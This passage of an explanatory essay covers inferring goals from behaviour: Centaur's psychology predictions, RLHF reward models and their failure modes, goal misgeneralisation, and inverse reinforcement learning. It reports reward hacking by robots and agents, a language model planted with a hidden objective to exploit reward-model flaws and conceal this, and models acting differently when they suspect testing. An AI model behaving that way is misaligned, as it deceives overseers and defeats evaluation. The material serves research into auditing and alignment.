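Centaur is given each participant's earlier answers before it predicts the next one. Someone who has pressed the left button nine times in a row will probably press it again, and a model can predict this without any information about what the button does. A cognitive model with no term for such habits would predict less well, even if it were right about how the person weighs rewards. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* raises this kind of worry. Predicting from habit would also explain some of Centaur's success on altered tasks, because replacing spaceships with magic carpets does not change how often people repeat a choice.

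*Can AI really simulate human thinking*, a Live Science report from May 2026, covers a more direct test by researchers at Zhejiang University. They removed the instructions from several tasks, or replaced them with an order to give the same answer every time. A model that followed the order would have stopped predicting the original participants' choices. Centaur often continued to predict them, in some tasks better than the cognitive models did. It did best with the original instructions, so it was using them to some extent. Binz and colleagues had not answered Live Science's questions when it published the report.

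Two other studies from 2025 found further differences between Centaur and people. Sarah Schröder and colleagues changed a few letters in descriptions of moral choices, for example replacing "to shame him" with "to shave him" in a description of cutting off an old man's beard. People's judgements changed a great deal, while those of Centaur and other language models changed much less. Sabrina Namazova and colleagues had Centaur simulate whole experiments without a real participant's choices to build on. Centaur predicted single choices well, but its behaviour in these simulations differed systematically from people's. A model that relied on the participant's habits would have this problem, because a simulation has no participant to copy.

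### Does Centaur explain anything?

*Centaur: A model without a theory*, by Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues, praises Psych-101 as a resource but disputes that Centaur contributes to a theory of cognition. They found that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, where people manage about seven. The process that produces Centaur's answers in such a test therefore lacks one of the best-known limits of human memory.

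*Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is a model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanisms. It also argues that the same method could fit almost any data with some regularity, whether or not they came from people. Binz and colleagues found that, in one game, Centaur correctly predicted 64 per cent of people's choices but only 35 per cent of artificial players' choices. This shows that the trained model is specific to people, but it does not rebut the objection, because the researchers could have trained the same network on the artificial players instead.

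The two sides are closer than they seem on whether Centaur is already a theory. Binz and colleagues say the next step is to turn the model into a unified theory, and they demonstrate on a small scale how Centaur could help. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. The researchers asked DeepSeek-R1, another language model, to describe the participants' strategy. In its description, participants counted the positive ratings and used the most reliable expert to break ties.

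As a formal model, this rule scored 181.7 on a measure of misfit that penalises extra parameters. It fitted better than the three strategies in the original study, but Centaur scored 72.5, so the rule was missing something predictable. The researchers found that in all the choices that Centaur predicted and the rule did not, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings but the support of a more reliable expert. A new model that took a weighted average of the two considerations scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur.

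Centaur showed here how much a theory had left to explain, as the lookup table did for prospect theory. Economists have used flexible predictors in the same way. Liang describes a study in which an algorithm predicted play in unfamiliar games better than the leading theory did. In the games where only the algorithm predicted correctly, players had avoided risky payoffs, and adding risk aversion to the theory made it as accurate as the algorithm.

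The new rule for the product ratings plausibly describes how people combined the experts' opinions, though other rules might fit equally well. It could not reveal a goal, because the experimenters had supplied one by asking participants to choose the better product.

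## Learned reward models and the goals of AI systems

Centaur only had to predict people's choices. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), companies train a network, called a reward model, to predict which of two responses a person would prefer, and then train a language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. This use of predictions is riskier because the language model learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly by mistake. After training, researchers may also want to know what goal the AI system has learned, in which case they treat the system as the agent and its behaviour as the data.

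### How a reward model learns

Human judges read a prompt with two responses, A and B, and say which is better. Most reward models rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Here r is the score that the network assigns to a response. The formula is the softmax with two options and σ = 1, so the Bradley–Terry model is a choice rule. A reward model is therefore a structural model of the judges. It assumes that each response has a fixed value to them and that they pick the one they value less only because of noise. Training fits the network to the judges' choices by maximum likelihood.

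Learned reward models have the same identification and misspecification problems described earlier. Comparisons cannot determine the level of the scores, just as choices could not determine the level of Q. If judges cannot check the facts and favour confident answers, the model will score confidence as if it were part of what the judges value.

The language model then trains to maximise

average r − λ · D(π‖π₀)

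where π₀ is its decision rule before this training, D is the KL divergence, and λ sets the penalty for drifting away from π₀. A simpler method, best-of-N, leaves the language model alone. It generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

### A test in unchanged conditions

Researchers usually judge a reward model by its held-out accuracy, the share of new comparisons in which it scores the better response higher. The first widely used test, RewardBench, has 2,985 prompts with two responses each, according to *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024). *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder. For most of its 1,865 prompts, the reward model has to score the one good response above three others, so guessing gives 25 per cent accuracy instead of 50. One category has prompts with several right answers. If the prompt is to name a colour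 of the rainbow, the reward model should score "red" and "green" about equally, and both well above any wrong answer.

These benchmarks use fixed responses, but training changes the language model's responses by favouring those that score well. Suppose that, before training, one response in 1,000 cites an invented source, and that the reward model wrongly scores these responses 1 unit above the rest. It ranks the rest perfectly, with only tiny differences between their scores. About one random pair in 500 includes a response with an invented source, so the reward model's accuracy is at least 99.8 per cent. The language model that maximises the objective above gives each response a probability proportional to π₀ · exp(r/λ). With λ = 0.1, the share of responses that cite invented sources would rise from 0.1 per cent to about 96 per cent.

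Lukas Fluri and colleagues proved in 2024 that this problem is general. If the comparisons cover every possible behaviour, a small enough error in the reward model guarantees low regret. But for any error above zero, there are sets of comparisons on which a reward model can have an error that small and still lead to high regret. This happens when some bad behaviour is so rare in the data that a large mistake about it hardly affects the average error. A penalty for drifting from π₀ does not always remove the problem, as the example shows.

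### Accurate predictions from the wrong features

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) reports this failure in three simulated tasks, in which a robot had to reach a target, feed a patient with a spoon, or scratch an itch on a patient's arm. Each task had a true reward function, which a simulated judge used to compare recordings that ranged from expert to random movement. The reward models learned from 52,326 comparisons, and new robots then trained on the models' scores.

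| Task | Reward model's held-out accuracy | Success after training on learned reward | Success after training on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the failing robots scored higher on the learned reward function than robots that did the task properly, so they had not simply failed to learn. In the reaching task, the failing robot scored 45.0 and the competent one scored 3.4.

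In most of the feeding recordings, the spoon approached the patient from the front, so moving it further in the same direction brought it closer to the mouth. The reward model learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth, and the robot carried the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. The reaching robot folded its arm and spun. Fast movement was correlated with slightly higher reward in the recordings, so the reward model mistakenly gave a small reward for speed, and the robot got a large score by spinning very fast.

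Some reward models with 99.5 per cent accuracy produced worse-performing robots than others that had learned from less data and had 98.5 per cent accuracy. When the reward model could not observe the food, the feeding robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and its success rate fell from 97 to 4 per cent. A robot with the same limited view succeeded 99 per cent of the time when trained on the true reward, so a robot could still achieve the goal without the information the reward model needed to infer it.

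Tien and colleagues also tried penalising a robot for straying from the situations in the recordings, similar to RLHF's penalty on drift. The robot exploited the combined score and did even worse. In the scratching task, more comparisons and larger networks did not help either. Success improved sharply only when the researchers gave the reward model a ready-made signal for whether the robot had scratched the itch, which specified most of the goal.

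### Judges who look ahead

The simulated judge compared total reward, as the standard method assumes. When A is a clip of behaviour, that method defines r(A) as the sum of the clip's rewards. Human judges may also consider where the agent is heading. Suppose that each step in a maze gives a reward of −1 until the agent gets out. In one clip the agent takes two steps towards the exit, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips total −2, so the standard method predicts that judges will split evenly, but most people would prefer the clip in which the agent moves towards the exit.

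*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) instead assumes that judges consider how much each step gives up compared with the best available step. This quantity is the advantage, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s). A step towards the exit has an advantage of 0. A step away has an advantage of −2, because that step and the one needed to undo it each have a reward of −1. The clips' total advantages now differ by 4, so the judge prefers the first clip 98 per cent of the time.

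If judges choose this way and the analyst uses the standard method, the "reward function" the analyst learns is really the advantage. This is the true reward after potential-based shaping with h = V, so it leads to the right behaviour as long as the environment stays the same. Knox and colleagues think this may explain why the standard method works so well in practice, even though it describes human judges poorly.

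An estimate of the advantage can still cause problems when it is used as a reward. If all clips are equally long, the comparisons cannot detect a constant added to every step. If the estimate is 1.5 too high at every step, a step towards the exit gives a reward of 1.5 and a step back gives −0.5. Each round trip then adds 1 to the agent's total, so it does best by pacing back and forth forever. If the estimate is too low, the agent would hurry to end the task in any way it could. Knox and colleagues trained agents in 1,080 runs on 90 small grid worlds and found 75 in which treating the advantage as a reward changed the agent's performance. Whether loops gave a positive total reward correctly predicted the direction of the change in 73 of them. Adding clips that continue after the task has ended, with no further reward, reduces the problem but does not eliminate it.

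Most RLHF for language models treats each reply as a complete task, so there are no loops to exploit, and a reward model that measures advantage ranks the replies correctly. But the reward model measures which replies judges consider good moves, and this depends on what the judges expect to happen next as well as on what they want.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how much damage can result from confusing a state's value with its reward. In their model, judges score a clip by its total reward plus the value of the state in which it ends. The analyst uses the standard method to fit a reward that depends only on the state. If the judges compare single steps from the same starting state, the method learns the value function V, up to a constant. An agent trained on V is rewarded for being in a promising state, even if it never makes use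 of that state.

In their example, an agent starts in a common state, from which it can move on only rarely, say on 1 per cent of attempts. When an attempt succeeds, the agent reaches an intermediate state with a reward of −1, where it can stay or continue to a goal with a reward of 100. After the goal it returns to the common state.

| | Common state | Intermediate state | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
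| True reward | 0 | −1 | 100 |
| Learned reward | 0 | 97 | 99 |

Under the true reward, the best plan is always to move on, which earns an average of 0.97 per period. Under the learned reward, the agent does best by staying in the intermediate state permanently, because leaving leads to one period at the goal and then about 100 periods in the common state. Staying earns a true reward of −1 per period, the lowest possible. A reward function made up of 97 per cent true reward and 3 per cent value would have the same result.

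Making the reward depend only on states helped with the disabled ant, but it does not help here, because the judges follow a different rule from the one the analyst assumes.

The confusion also occurs in practice. In 2018 Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games on rewards learned from human judgements. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a simulated garden in which an agent should water every tomato plant. Under the learned reward function, the agent received reward for entering any square with tomatoes, so it stayed with one plant. New comparisons did not reliably correct this, and the agent's performance rose and fell as they arrived.

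Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Patients might practise going without hand-washing, first for a minute and then for longer. A reward model trained on good therapists' sessions might score each short success highly. The AI therapist could then keep collecting that reward by repeating the first exercise indefinitely, whereas curing the patient would end the sessions.

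### Do better scores produce better systems?

A reward model's accuracy is a good guide to how well it works in best-of-N sampling. Malik and colleagues used each of 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses per question, with questions on maths, coding, general knowledge and other subjects. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of its choices was 0.87. Best-of-N only selects among responses from the original language model, so the conditions stay close to those of the benchmark. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this method.

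The results for training are less clear. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train one language model. The weakest reward models tended to produce weaker systems, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced systems that performed about equally well. Some of the highest-scoring reward models produced much worse systems because they came from a different line of language models or had learned from different kinds of prompts. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good training.

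Razin and colleagues explain part of the gap. In a simplified version of RLHF without the drift penalty, training changes the log-weight of a response y at the rate

π(y) · (r(y) − r̄)

where r̄ is the average reward of the system's current responses. If the responses it usually gives all have nearly the same score, every rate is close to zero and the system hardly learns, even when the tiny differences are in exactly the right order. Accuracy depends only on the order. The speed of learning also depends on the variance of the scores across the system's own responses, so a reward model that teaches one language model well may teach another badly.

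They tested this on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using a strong existing reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human judgement. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's rankings, and these ranked between 59 and 66 per cent of pairs of the language model's own responses correctly. A sixth was perfectly accurate because it kept ArmoRM's ranking exactly, but it reduced the gaps between scores. The language model learned more slowly from the sixth than from less accurate reward models. For the first few passes through the data, one of the inaccurate reward models worked better than ArmoRM itself.

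After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance of the scores and −0.28 with accuracy on the system's own responses. The correlation was highest, at 0.94, for a measure that combined variance with accuracy. These figures come from a handful of reward models, one of which the researchers designed to be accurate but slow, so the negative correlation is weak evidence about reward models in general. Accuracy also matters more in longer training. Under the less accurate reward models, the true reward stopped rising sooner, and it can eventually fall.

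*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a case that fits this explanation. A reward model with 8 billion parameters was very accurate on a fixed set of responses, but it gave nearly constant scores within each group of four candidate answers. The training method learns from score differences within a group, so these scores gave it little to use. A reward model with 1.7 billion parameters spread its scores more widely and produced a better system.

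Some errors in a reward model can even help training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that could give an excellent answer with a reward of 1, a mediocre one with 0.8, or a bad one with −1. Suppose it currently gives these answers 1, 20 and 79 per cent of the time. By the formula above, the weight of the mediocre answer grows about 17 times as fast as that of the excellent one, because the language model gives it much more often. Soon nearly all its answers are mediocre and have the same reward, so learning stalls. A reward model that wrongly scored the mediocre answer at −1 would describe people's values less accurately, but it would prevent this stall and train the language model better.

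Shang and colleagues therefore designed versions of accuracy that ignore errors unlikely to do harm. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each. The new measures usually predicted the gain in true reward better than plain accuracy did, but their correlations with that gain stayed below 0.4, and some were negative.

Alibaba's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) warns that a reward model with a higher benchmark score does not necessarily produce a better system when used in training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* found that among the best reward models of the time, higher RewardBench scores were associated with worse results after training. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model led the system to write longer answers, while training with a 72-billion-parameter one kept the length stable and produced better results in conversation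 and maths.

Benchmarks predict the results of training better when they test the judgements that the training will use. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) used 17 reward models to train a language model on prompts in many languages. Accuracy on a benchmark of cultural knowledge accounted for more than 60 per cent of the variation in the trained systems' performance, while an older multilingual benchmark accounted for less than 10 per cent. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow the tastes of individual users, had a rank correlation of 0.37 with the results of training, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for two rival benchmarks.

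Many of these studies measure success with another reward model. In the experiments by Razin, Shang and their colleagues, the "true" reward is ArmoRM, which was trained on human judgements. The results therefore show how well one reward model can stand in for another, but not whether either captures what people want.

### The right verdict for the wrong reason

Some reward models write out their reasons before giving a verdict. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) uses these reasons to check whether a model that reaches the correct verdict does so for a good reason. In its example, a user has frozen during a presentation. One response is sympathetic and offers some advice in bullet points, while the other is a clinical paragraph about the amygdala. A reward model correctly prefers the first, but gives the bullet points as its reason. A language model trained on such verdicts could learn to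 add bullet points to all its responses.

Lai and colleagues compared two reward models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. A language model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving. When the language model was trained with RRM-32B, its reward also rose steadily, but its performance on tests of general ability, science, coding and instruction-following collapsed. On one benchmark, RRM-32B gave unsound reasons for 59 per cent of its correct verdicts, compared with 40 per cent for Qwen3-14B.

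Across the reward models that Lai and colleagues tested, the share of correct verdicts had a correlation of between 0.22 and 0.38 with the trained system's performance. The correlation rose to between 0.92 and 0.96 when they counted a verdict as correct only if the reason given for it was also sound. The comparison covers few reward models, and another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, both wrote most of the reference reasons and did the grading. Gemini 3 Pro also had the best result, with unsound reasons for 1.7 per cent of its correct verdicts on RewardBench 2. The main finding is supported by a more direct test, in which Lai and colleagues trained some reward models to give sound reasons as well as correct verdicts. Language models that learned from these averaged 59.7 and 61.7 on the final tests, compared with 57.6 and 59.4 for those whose reward models had trained on verdicts alone.

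A written reason is still only more behaviour. A reward model could learn to mention sympathy while its verdict depended on bullet points.

### A correct reward can teach the wrong goal

Even a perfect reward model would not guarantee that the trained system has the intended goal. In CoinRun, a simple video game, an agent is rewarded for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When Lauro Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in 2022, the trained agents often ran past it to the end, still jumping over obstacles and avoiding monsters. Langosco and colleagues used the term "goal misgeneralisation" for this kind of failure, in which an agent keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal.

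*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes such agents as confusing "running to the right" with "getting the coin". The two goals are observationally equivalent on the training levels, where either one predicts every move. Tien and colleagues' robots failed because their reward function was wrong, whereas the CoinRun agent failed with a reward that was correct throughout, because the training levels did not favour either goal. Randomising the coin's position in as few as 2 per cent of the training levels made the failure much less common, because the two goals predict different moves in those levels.

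The agent may also have had no goal in any strong sense. A reduced-form rule such as "keep moving right and jump when something is in the way" predicts the same behaviour. An experimenter could distinguish this rule from the goal of reaching the right-hand end by building a level in which the agent must first move left to get there.

### Inferring a language model's reward

Researchers can also apply inverse reinforcement learning to a language model. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues showed in 2023 that the solution to the RLHF objective also works backwards. If training found the best possible decision rule π, then for each prompt

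r(y) = λ log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) + a constant

An analyst with access to the model before and after training could therefore calculate the reward. If the trained model gives one reply 20 times as often as before and another half as often, the first reply's reward was 3.7λ higher. But the formula, like the log π reward, fits any pair of models that give every reply a nonzero probability, however the first was changed into the second. It recovers the developers' reward only if training reached its optimum, and it gives no information about prompts that the analyst has not tried.

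In 2024 Jared Joselowitz and colleagues tried IRL on small language models that had learned through RLHF to avoid toxic text. The best of the inferred reward functions predicted human preferences with at least 80 per cent accuracy. New language models trained on the inferred rewards did about as well as the originals on toxicity tests, or better. The researchers also found that different reward functions could explain the behaviour about equally well. Their results show that IRL can recover a usable summary of one known training goal. The problem is harder for a developer who does not know what a system has learned, because there are no human labels to check the answer against.

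### Utilities from forced choices

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues looked for broader goals in language models by asking them to choose between pairs of outcomes described in words, such as receiving a sum of money or saving a number of lives. They fitted a utility to each outcome using a model similar to Bradley–Terry, but with normally distributed noise. Larger language models gave more consistent answers, and a single set of utilities predicted their answers better. In open-ended questions, larger models also chose outcomes with high fitted utility more often. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge in language models as they grow.

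In their most striking result, the fitted utilities implied that GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Such a ratio can come from a weak tendency. Suppose that a model's utility for saving n people is 0.2 times the natural logarithm of n, plus a constant for each country. An exchange rate of ten to one then requires a difference of only 0.46 between the constants. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a model with these utilities would choose the favoured country 61 per cent of the time when the numbers of people saved are equal.

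Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argued in 2025 that small changes in method can alter the preferences researchers find in language models. When they let GPT-4o answer that two outcomes were equally good, it usually did so, and most of the apparent ranking of nationalities disappeared. A forced choice cannot record indifference directly. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question with the options in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would correctly be classified as indifferent. But any slight tendency to favor one outcome across both orders would still count as a preference.

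Language models may still have stable preferences despite this criticism. People's answers to surveys also shift with the wording, and some of the models' choices may stay the same under every wording. But high accuracy on new questions in the same format shows only that the fitted utilities predict choices under unchanged conditions. If a small change of format reverses the ranking, the utilities describe how the model answers questions in the original format, and a developer should not expect them to predict what the model would do with real lives at stake.

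### Hidden objectives that researchers planted

For most AI systems, nobody can check a claim about the system's goals against a known answer. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic avoided this problem by training a language model to have a hidden objective and asking other researchers to find it. Marks's team first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 supposed flaws in reward models, such as giving high scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these flaws and to avoid revealing that it did so.

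The researchers held back five of the flaws from the second stage. The model exploited these too, although no one had rewarded it for doing so. A general goal of getting high scores from reward models predicts this, at least for flaws the model has read about, but a set of separate habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, does not.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three of them found it, and these teams could search the training data and examine the model's internal workings as well as talk to it. The fourth team could only talk to the model, and it failed. Because only one team had such limited access, this is weak evidence that conversation is not enough, but it fits the general problem of inferring goals from behaviour alone. The planted objective may also have been easier to find than one that arose naturally, because the training data included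 documents describing it.

AuditBench (2026) extends the method to 56 language models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including flattery and secret political loyalties. An AI agent investigates the models with different sets of tools. It did best with tools that only send prompts to the model, especially those that use other language models to generate varied prompts. Tools that examine the model's internal workings helped in some cases. Behaviour learned from documents was easier to find than behaviour learned from demonstrations, which supports the doubt about the first experiment.

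The investigators' questions are also part of the model's environment. Language models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and may then behave differently than they would with ordinary users. More tests of the same kind would not correct the errors this causes in a reward function fitted to the tests. If a model avoided flattery whenever it suspected a test, the fitted function would predict its behaviour in the next test very well, and the developer would learn about the flattery only from users.

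## Tests that bear on the inferred goal

Observationally equivalent reward functions get the same score on any held-out sample from the original conditions, so an analyst needs other tests to choose between them. For example, the agent in the building chooses between action a, which leads to a room with an exit, and action b, which leads to nothing. The true reward function gives a reward of 1 for leaving by the exit, and the shaped one gives a reward of 1 for choosing a. Both predict that the agent will choose a 73.1 per cent of the time.

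### Holding out a changed condition

In 2007 Michael Keane and Kenneth Wolpin tested a model of how American women decide about work, marriage, children and welfare. They fitted it to data on women in five states and held back the data from Texas, where welfare payments were much lower. The Texas data served as a proxy for a hypothetical cut in benefits in the five states, whereas a random holdout would have contained women under the same welfare rules as those in the training data.

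Passing such a test shows that the model correctly predicts the response to that change. Other parts of the reward function can still be wrong, as with the retirement models that predicted the response to a bonus but gave different estimates of how much men valued the future. A failed test is also ambiguous, because women in Texas might have had different preferences as well as lower benefits.

The test also depends on which change the analyst holds out. These are the forecasts of the two reward functions in the building, assuming that the agent always knows the conditions:

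| Condition | Chance of a, true reward | Chance of a, shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Exit open | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| Extra reward of 0.5 for leaving | 81.8% | 81.8% |
| Exit jams on one visit in 100 | 72.9% | 73.1% |
| Agent discounts the next step by half | 62.2% | 73.1% |
| Exit bricked up | 50.0% | 73.1% |

Holding out any number of days with the extra reward would not help distinguish the true reward function from the shaped one. On days with the exit bricked up, the true function would gain an average of 0.12 points of log score per choice over the shaped one. After 25 choices it would be about 3 points ahead, which corresponds to odds of 20 to 1 in its favor.

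### Two environments or two planning horizons

The analyst can also use the second condition to estimate the reward function. With the exit open, and σ = 1, the agent's choices reveal

log( π(a)/π(b) ) = r(a) − r(b) + β·r(exit)

The last term disappears when the exit is blocked. The left-hand side is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, so r(exit) must be 1 and r(a) must equal r(b). A second agent with the same rewards and a β of 0.5 would be just as useful, because its log-ratio would be 0.5.

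Cao and colleagues give the general condition for two environments with discount factors β₁ and β₂. Take two functions of the state, w₁ and w₂, and suppose that for every state and action

w₁(s) − β₁·E₁[w₁(s′)] = w₂(s) − β₂·E₂[w₂(s′)]

where E₁ and E₂ are expectations under each environment's transition probabilities. If this is possible only when at least one of the functions is constant, the two decision rules fix the reward up to a constant. Each side of the equation is a shaping term. As *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains, identification fails when one shaping in the first environment and another in the second turn the true reward function into the same false one.

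There may also be no reward function that fits both environments. Then the agent's rewards changed between them, or the assumed choice rule, beliefs or discount factors are wrong. Data from a single environment could never show this, because the log π reward always fits.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduce the condition to a test of a matrix's rank. For each action, they place I − β₁P₁ and I − β₂P₂ side by side, where I is the identity matrix, β₁ and β₂ are the discount factors in the two environments, and P₁ and P₂ hold the action's transition probabilities in each. They then stack these pairs for all the actions. With X states, the resulting matrix has 2X columns, and the reward is identified up to a constant exactly when the rank is 2X − 1. In a grid of 100 squares, the condition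 held when random slips were twice as common in one environment as in the other, and also when only the discount factor differed.

No number of environments is enough to fully identify an agent's goal if part of the state changes independently of the agent, as the weather does. Zurcher might enjoy sunny days, but his choices would be the same if he hated them, because he can't affect the weather.

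Predicting behaviour in a new environment requires less than full identification of the reward. Rolland and colleagues prove that every reward function that fits the first two environments predicts the right behaviour in a third if and only if observing the agent there would not rule out any of those functions. They tested this on a model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates for reasons outside the firm. The matrix had a rank of 552, short of the 799 needed to identify the reward, but observing the firm at two low levels of volatility was enough to predict its behaviour at a level 15 times the higher of the two.

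These results assume that the analyst knows the decision rules exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example of how the inference can fail when the rules are estimated. An agent wants to be in the second of two states. Its actions have no effect in one environment and only a slight effect in another, so an analyst who concluded that the agent wanted to avoid the second state would fit its behavior perfectly in the first environment and almost perfectly in the second. The rank condition holds however slight the effect is. But in a third environment, where the agent can choose to stay in the second state or leave it, acting on the reversed reward function loses about 4.8 units of reward, on a scale where a reward of 1 in every period would add up to 10.

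Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore measure how different the two environments are. In each environment, some changes to the reward function are undetectable, and these changes form a flat surface in the space of all reward functions. Adding the same amount to every reward is undetectable in both environments, so the two surfaces always share that direction. The angle θ is the smallest angle between the surfaces once the shared direction is set aside. If the inferred reward function explains both sets of behaviour to within a small error, the loss in any new environment is at most a constant times that error, divided by sin²(θ/2). Halving a small angle makes this limit about four times as large. The constant can be enormous, so the limit is more useful for comparing pairs of environments than for predicting an actual loss.

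The jammed exit in the table shows the same problem. An exit that jams on one visit in 100 identifies the reward in principle, but the forecasts differ by only 0.2 percentage points. An analyst would need about 200,000 choices for that gap to reach two standard errors, compared with about 19 if the exit were bricked up.

Analysts who can choose the environments should therefore choose informative ones. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) first observe the agent in each available environment, then repeatedly pick the environment where they would learn most about the parts of the reward they know least about. In their experiments, this method produced equally transferable reward functions with up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods they compared it with.

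### Measuring the distance to a known reward

In a simulation, the true reward function is known, so an analyst can compare the inferred one with it directly. Skalse and Abate point out that subtracting one from the other is misleading, because the size of the difference doesn't show whether the two functions rank decision rules the same way. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 changes the numbers greatly without changing the ranking. If all the rewards are tiny, reversing their signs reverses the ranking, even though the numbers hardly change.

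In 2020 Adam Gleave and colleagues proposed a distance called EPIC that ignores shaping and scale. It first converts each reward function into a standard form:

C(s,a,s′) = r(s,a,s′) + E[ β·r(s′,A,S′) − r(s,A,S′) − β·r(S,A,S′) ]

S and S′ are states and A is an action, all drawn at random from distributions the analyst chooses. Any shaping of r cancels out. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two standard forms. This distance is 0 for reward functions that differ only by shaping, an added constant or scale, and 1 for exact opposites.

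EPIC's random draws can include transitions that never happen, such as action a leading somewhere other than the room. This lets it distinguish the two reward functions in the building example, because one of them rewards a wherever it leads. But the EPIC distance can also be large between two reward functions that differ only in situations the agent will never encounter.

STARC, a family of distances that Joar Skalse and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the environment's actual transition probabilities. One version works as follows:

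1. Choose a reference decision rule, such as acting at random, and calculate the value V(s) of each state under it.
2. Replace the reward with r(s,a) + β·E[V(s′)] − V(s), which removes any shaping.
3. Divide the result by its overall size, which removes the scale. If the result is zero everywhere, leave it at zero.
4. Halve the distance between the two standardised functions.

STARC comes with a guarantee about regret. Let J(π) be the true reward that a decision rule π earns, and d the distance between the true and inferred reward functions. If the inferred function ranks π₂ at least as high as π₁, then

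J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ U · d · (max J − min J)

U is a constant that depends on the environment but not on the reward functions. If π₁ is the best rule under the true reward and π₂ the best under the inferred one, the left-hand side is the regret. With U = 2 and d = 0.05, the regret is at most 10 per cent of the gap between the best and worst rules. There is also a lower bound, so if d is large, trusting the inferred ranking would lose a lot of true reward for some pair of rules.

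The guarantee covers only the environment the analyst used to calculate d. The STARC distance between the true and shaped reward functions is 0 with the exit open but 0.5 with it bricked up, because the true function then makes every plan equally good while the shaped one still favours a. A low distance in one environment therefore doesn't show that a method will infer rewards that transfer to others, unless the analyst also calculates the distance there. Nobody knows the true rewards of real people, so an analyst can't calculate the distance for them at all.

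### Acting on the inferred reward

When the true reward function is unknown, an analyst can train a machine on the inferred one in a new environment and ask someone else to judge the result. This is a harder test than prediction, because training pushes the machine towards whatever the inferred reward function overvalues. Suppose that, in a new building, a leads to a dead end and b leads to the room with the exit. A perfect maximiser of the true reward function chooses b and leaves. A perfect maximiser of the shaped reward function chooses a and gets stuck, which an observer would notice without knowing the true reward function.

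A test of an inferred reward function has to use a different standard from the one that produced the function. Rawat and Rust describe what they believe is the largest published use of inverse reinforcement learning, in which Google Maps learned route preferences from 110 million trips. Its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent, but the developers measured quality by how well the routes matched trips that people had taken, which is a form of held-out accuracy. Asking travellers whether they preferred the new routes would have been closer to an independent test.

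The machine may do badly because of its training rather than the inferred reward function, a possibility that Tien and colleagues ruled out for their robots. If it does well, the reward function is good enough for that environment, as far as the judge can tell. A judge who checks only whether the machine reached the exit would not notice any furniture it broke on the way.

### Restrictions that the data could reject

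If a model has more facts to match than parameters, it can usually match them all only if its assumptions are right. Economists call the extra conditions over-identifying restrictions and test them with the J-statistic, which adds up the gaps between the model and the facts that remain at the best fit, measured against sampling error.

With the exit open, the analyst has only one observed frequency from which to estimate one unknown reward, so either reward function fits and neither can be tested. Suppose the agent chooses *a* 73 times out of 100 with the exit open and 50 times out of 100 with it bricked up. A model in which only *a* carries a reward predicts the same frequency in both conditions. Its J-statistic is about 12, above the 5 per cent critical value of 3.8, so the test rejects the model. A model in which only the exit carries a reward fits both frequencies exactly.

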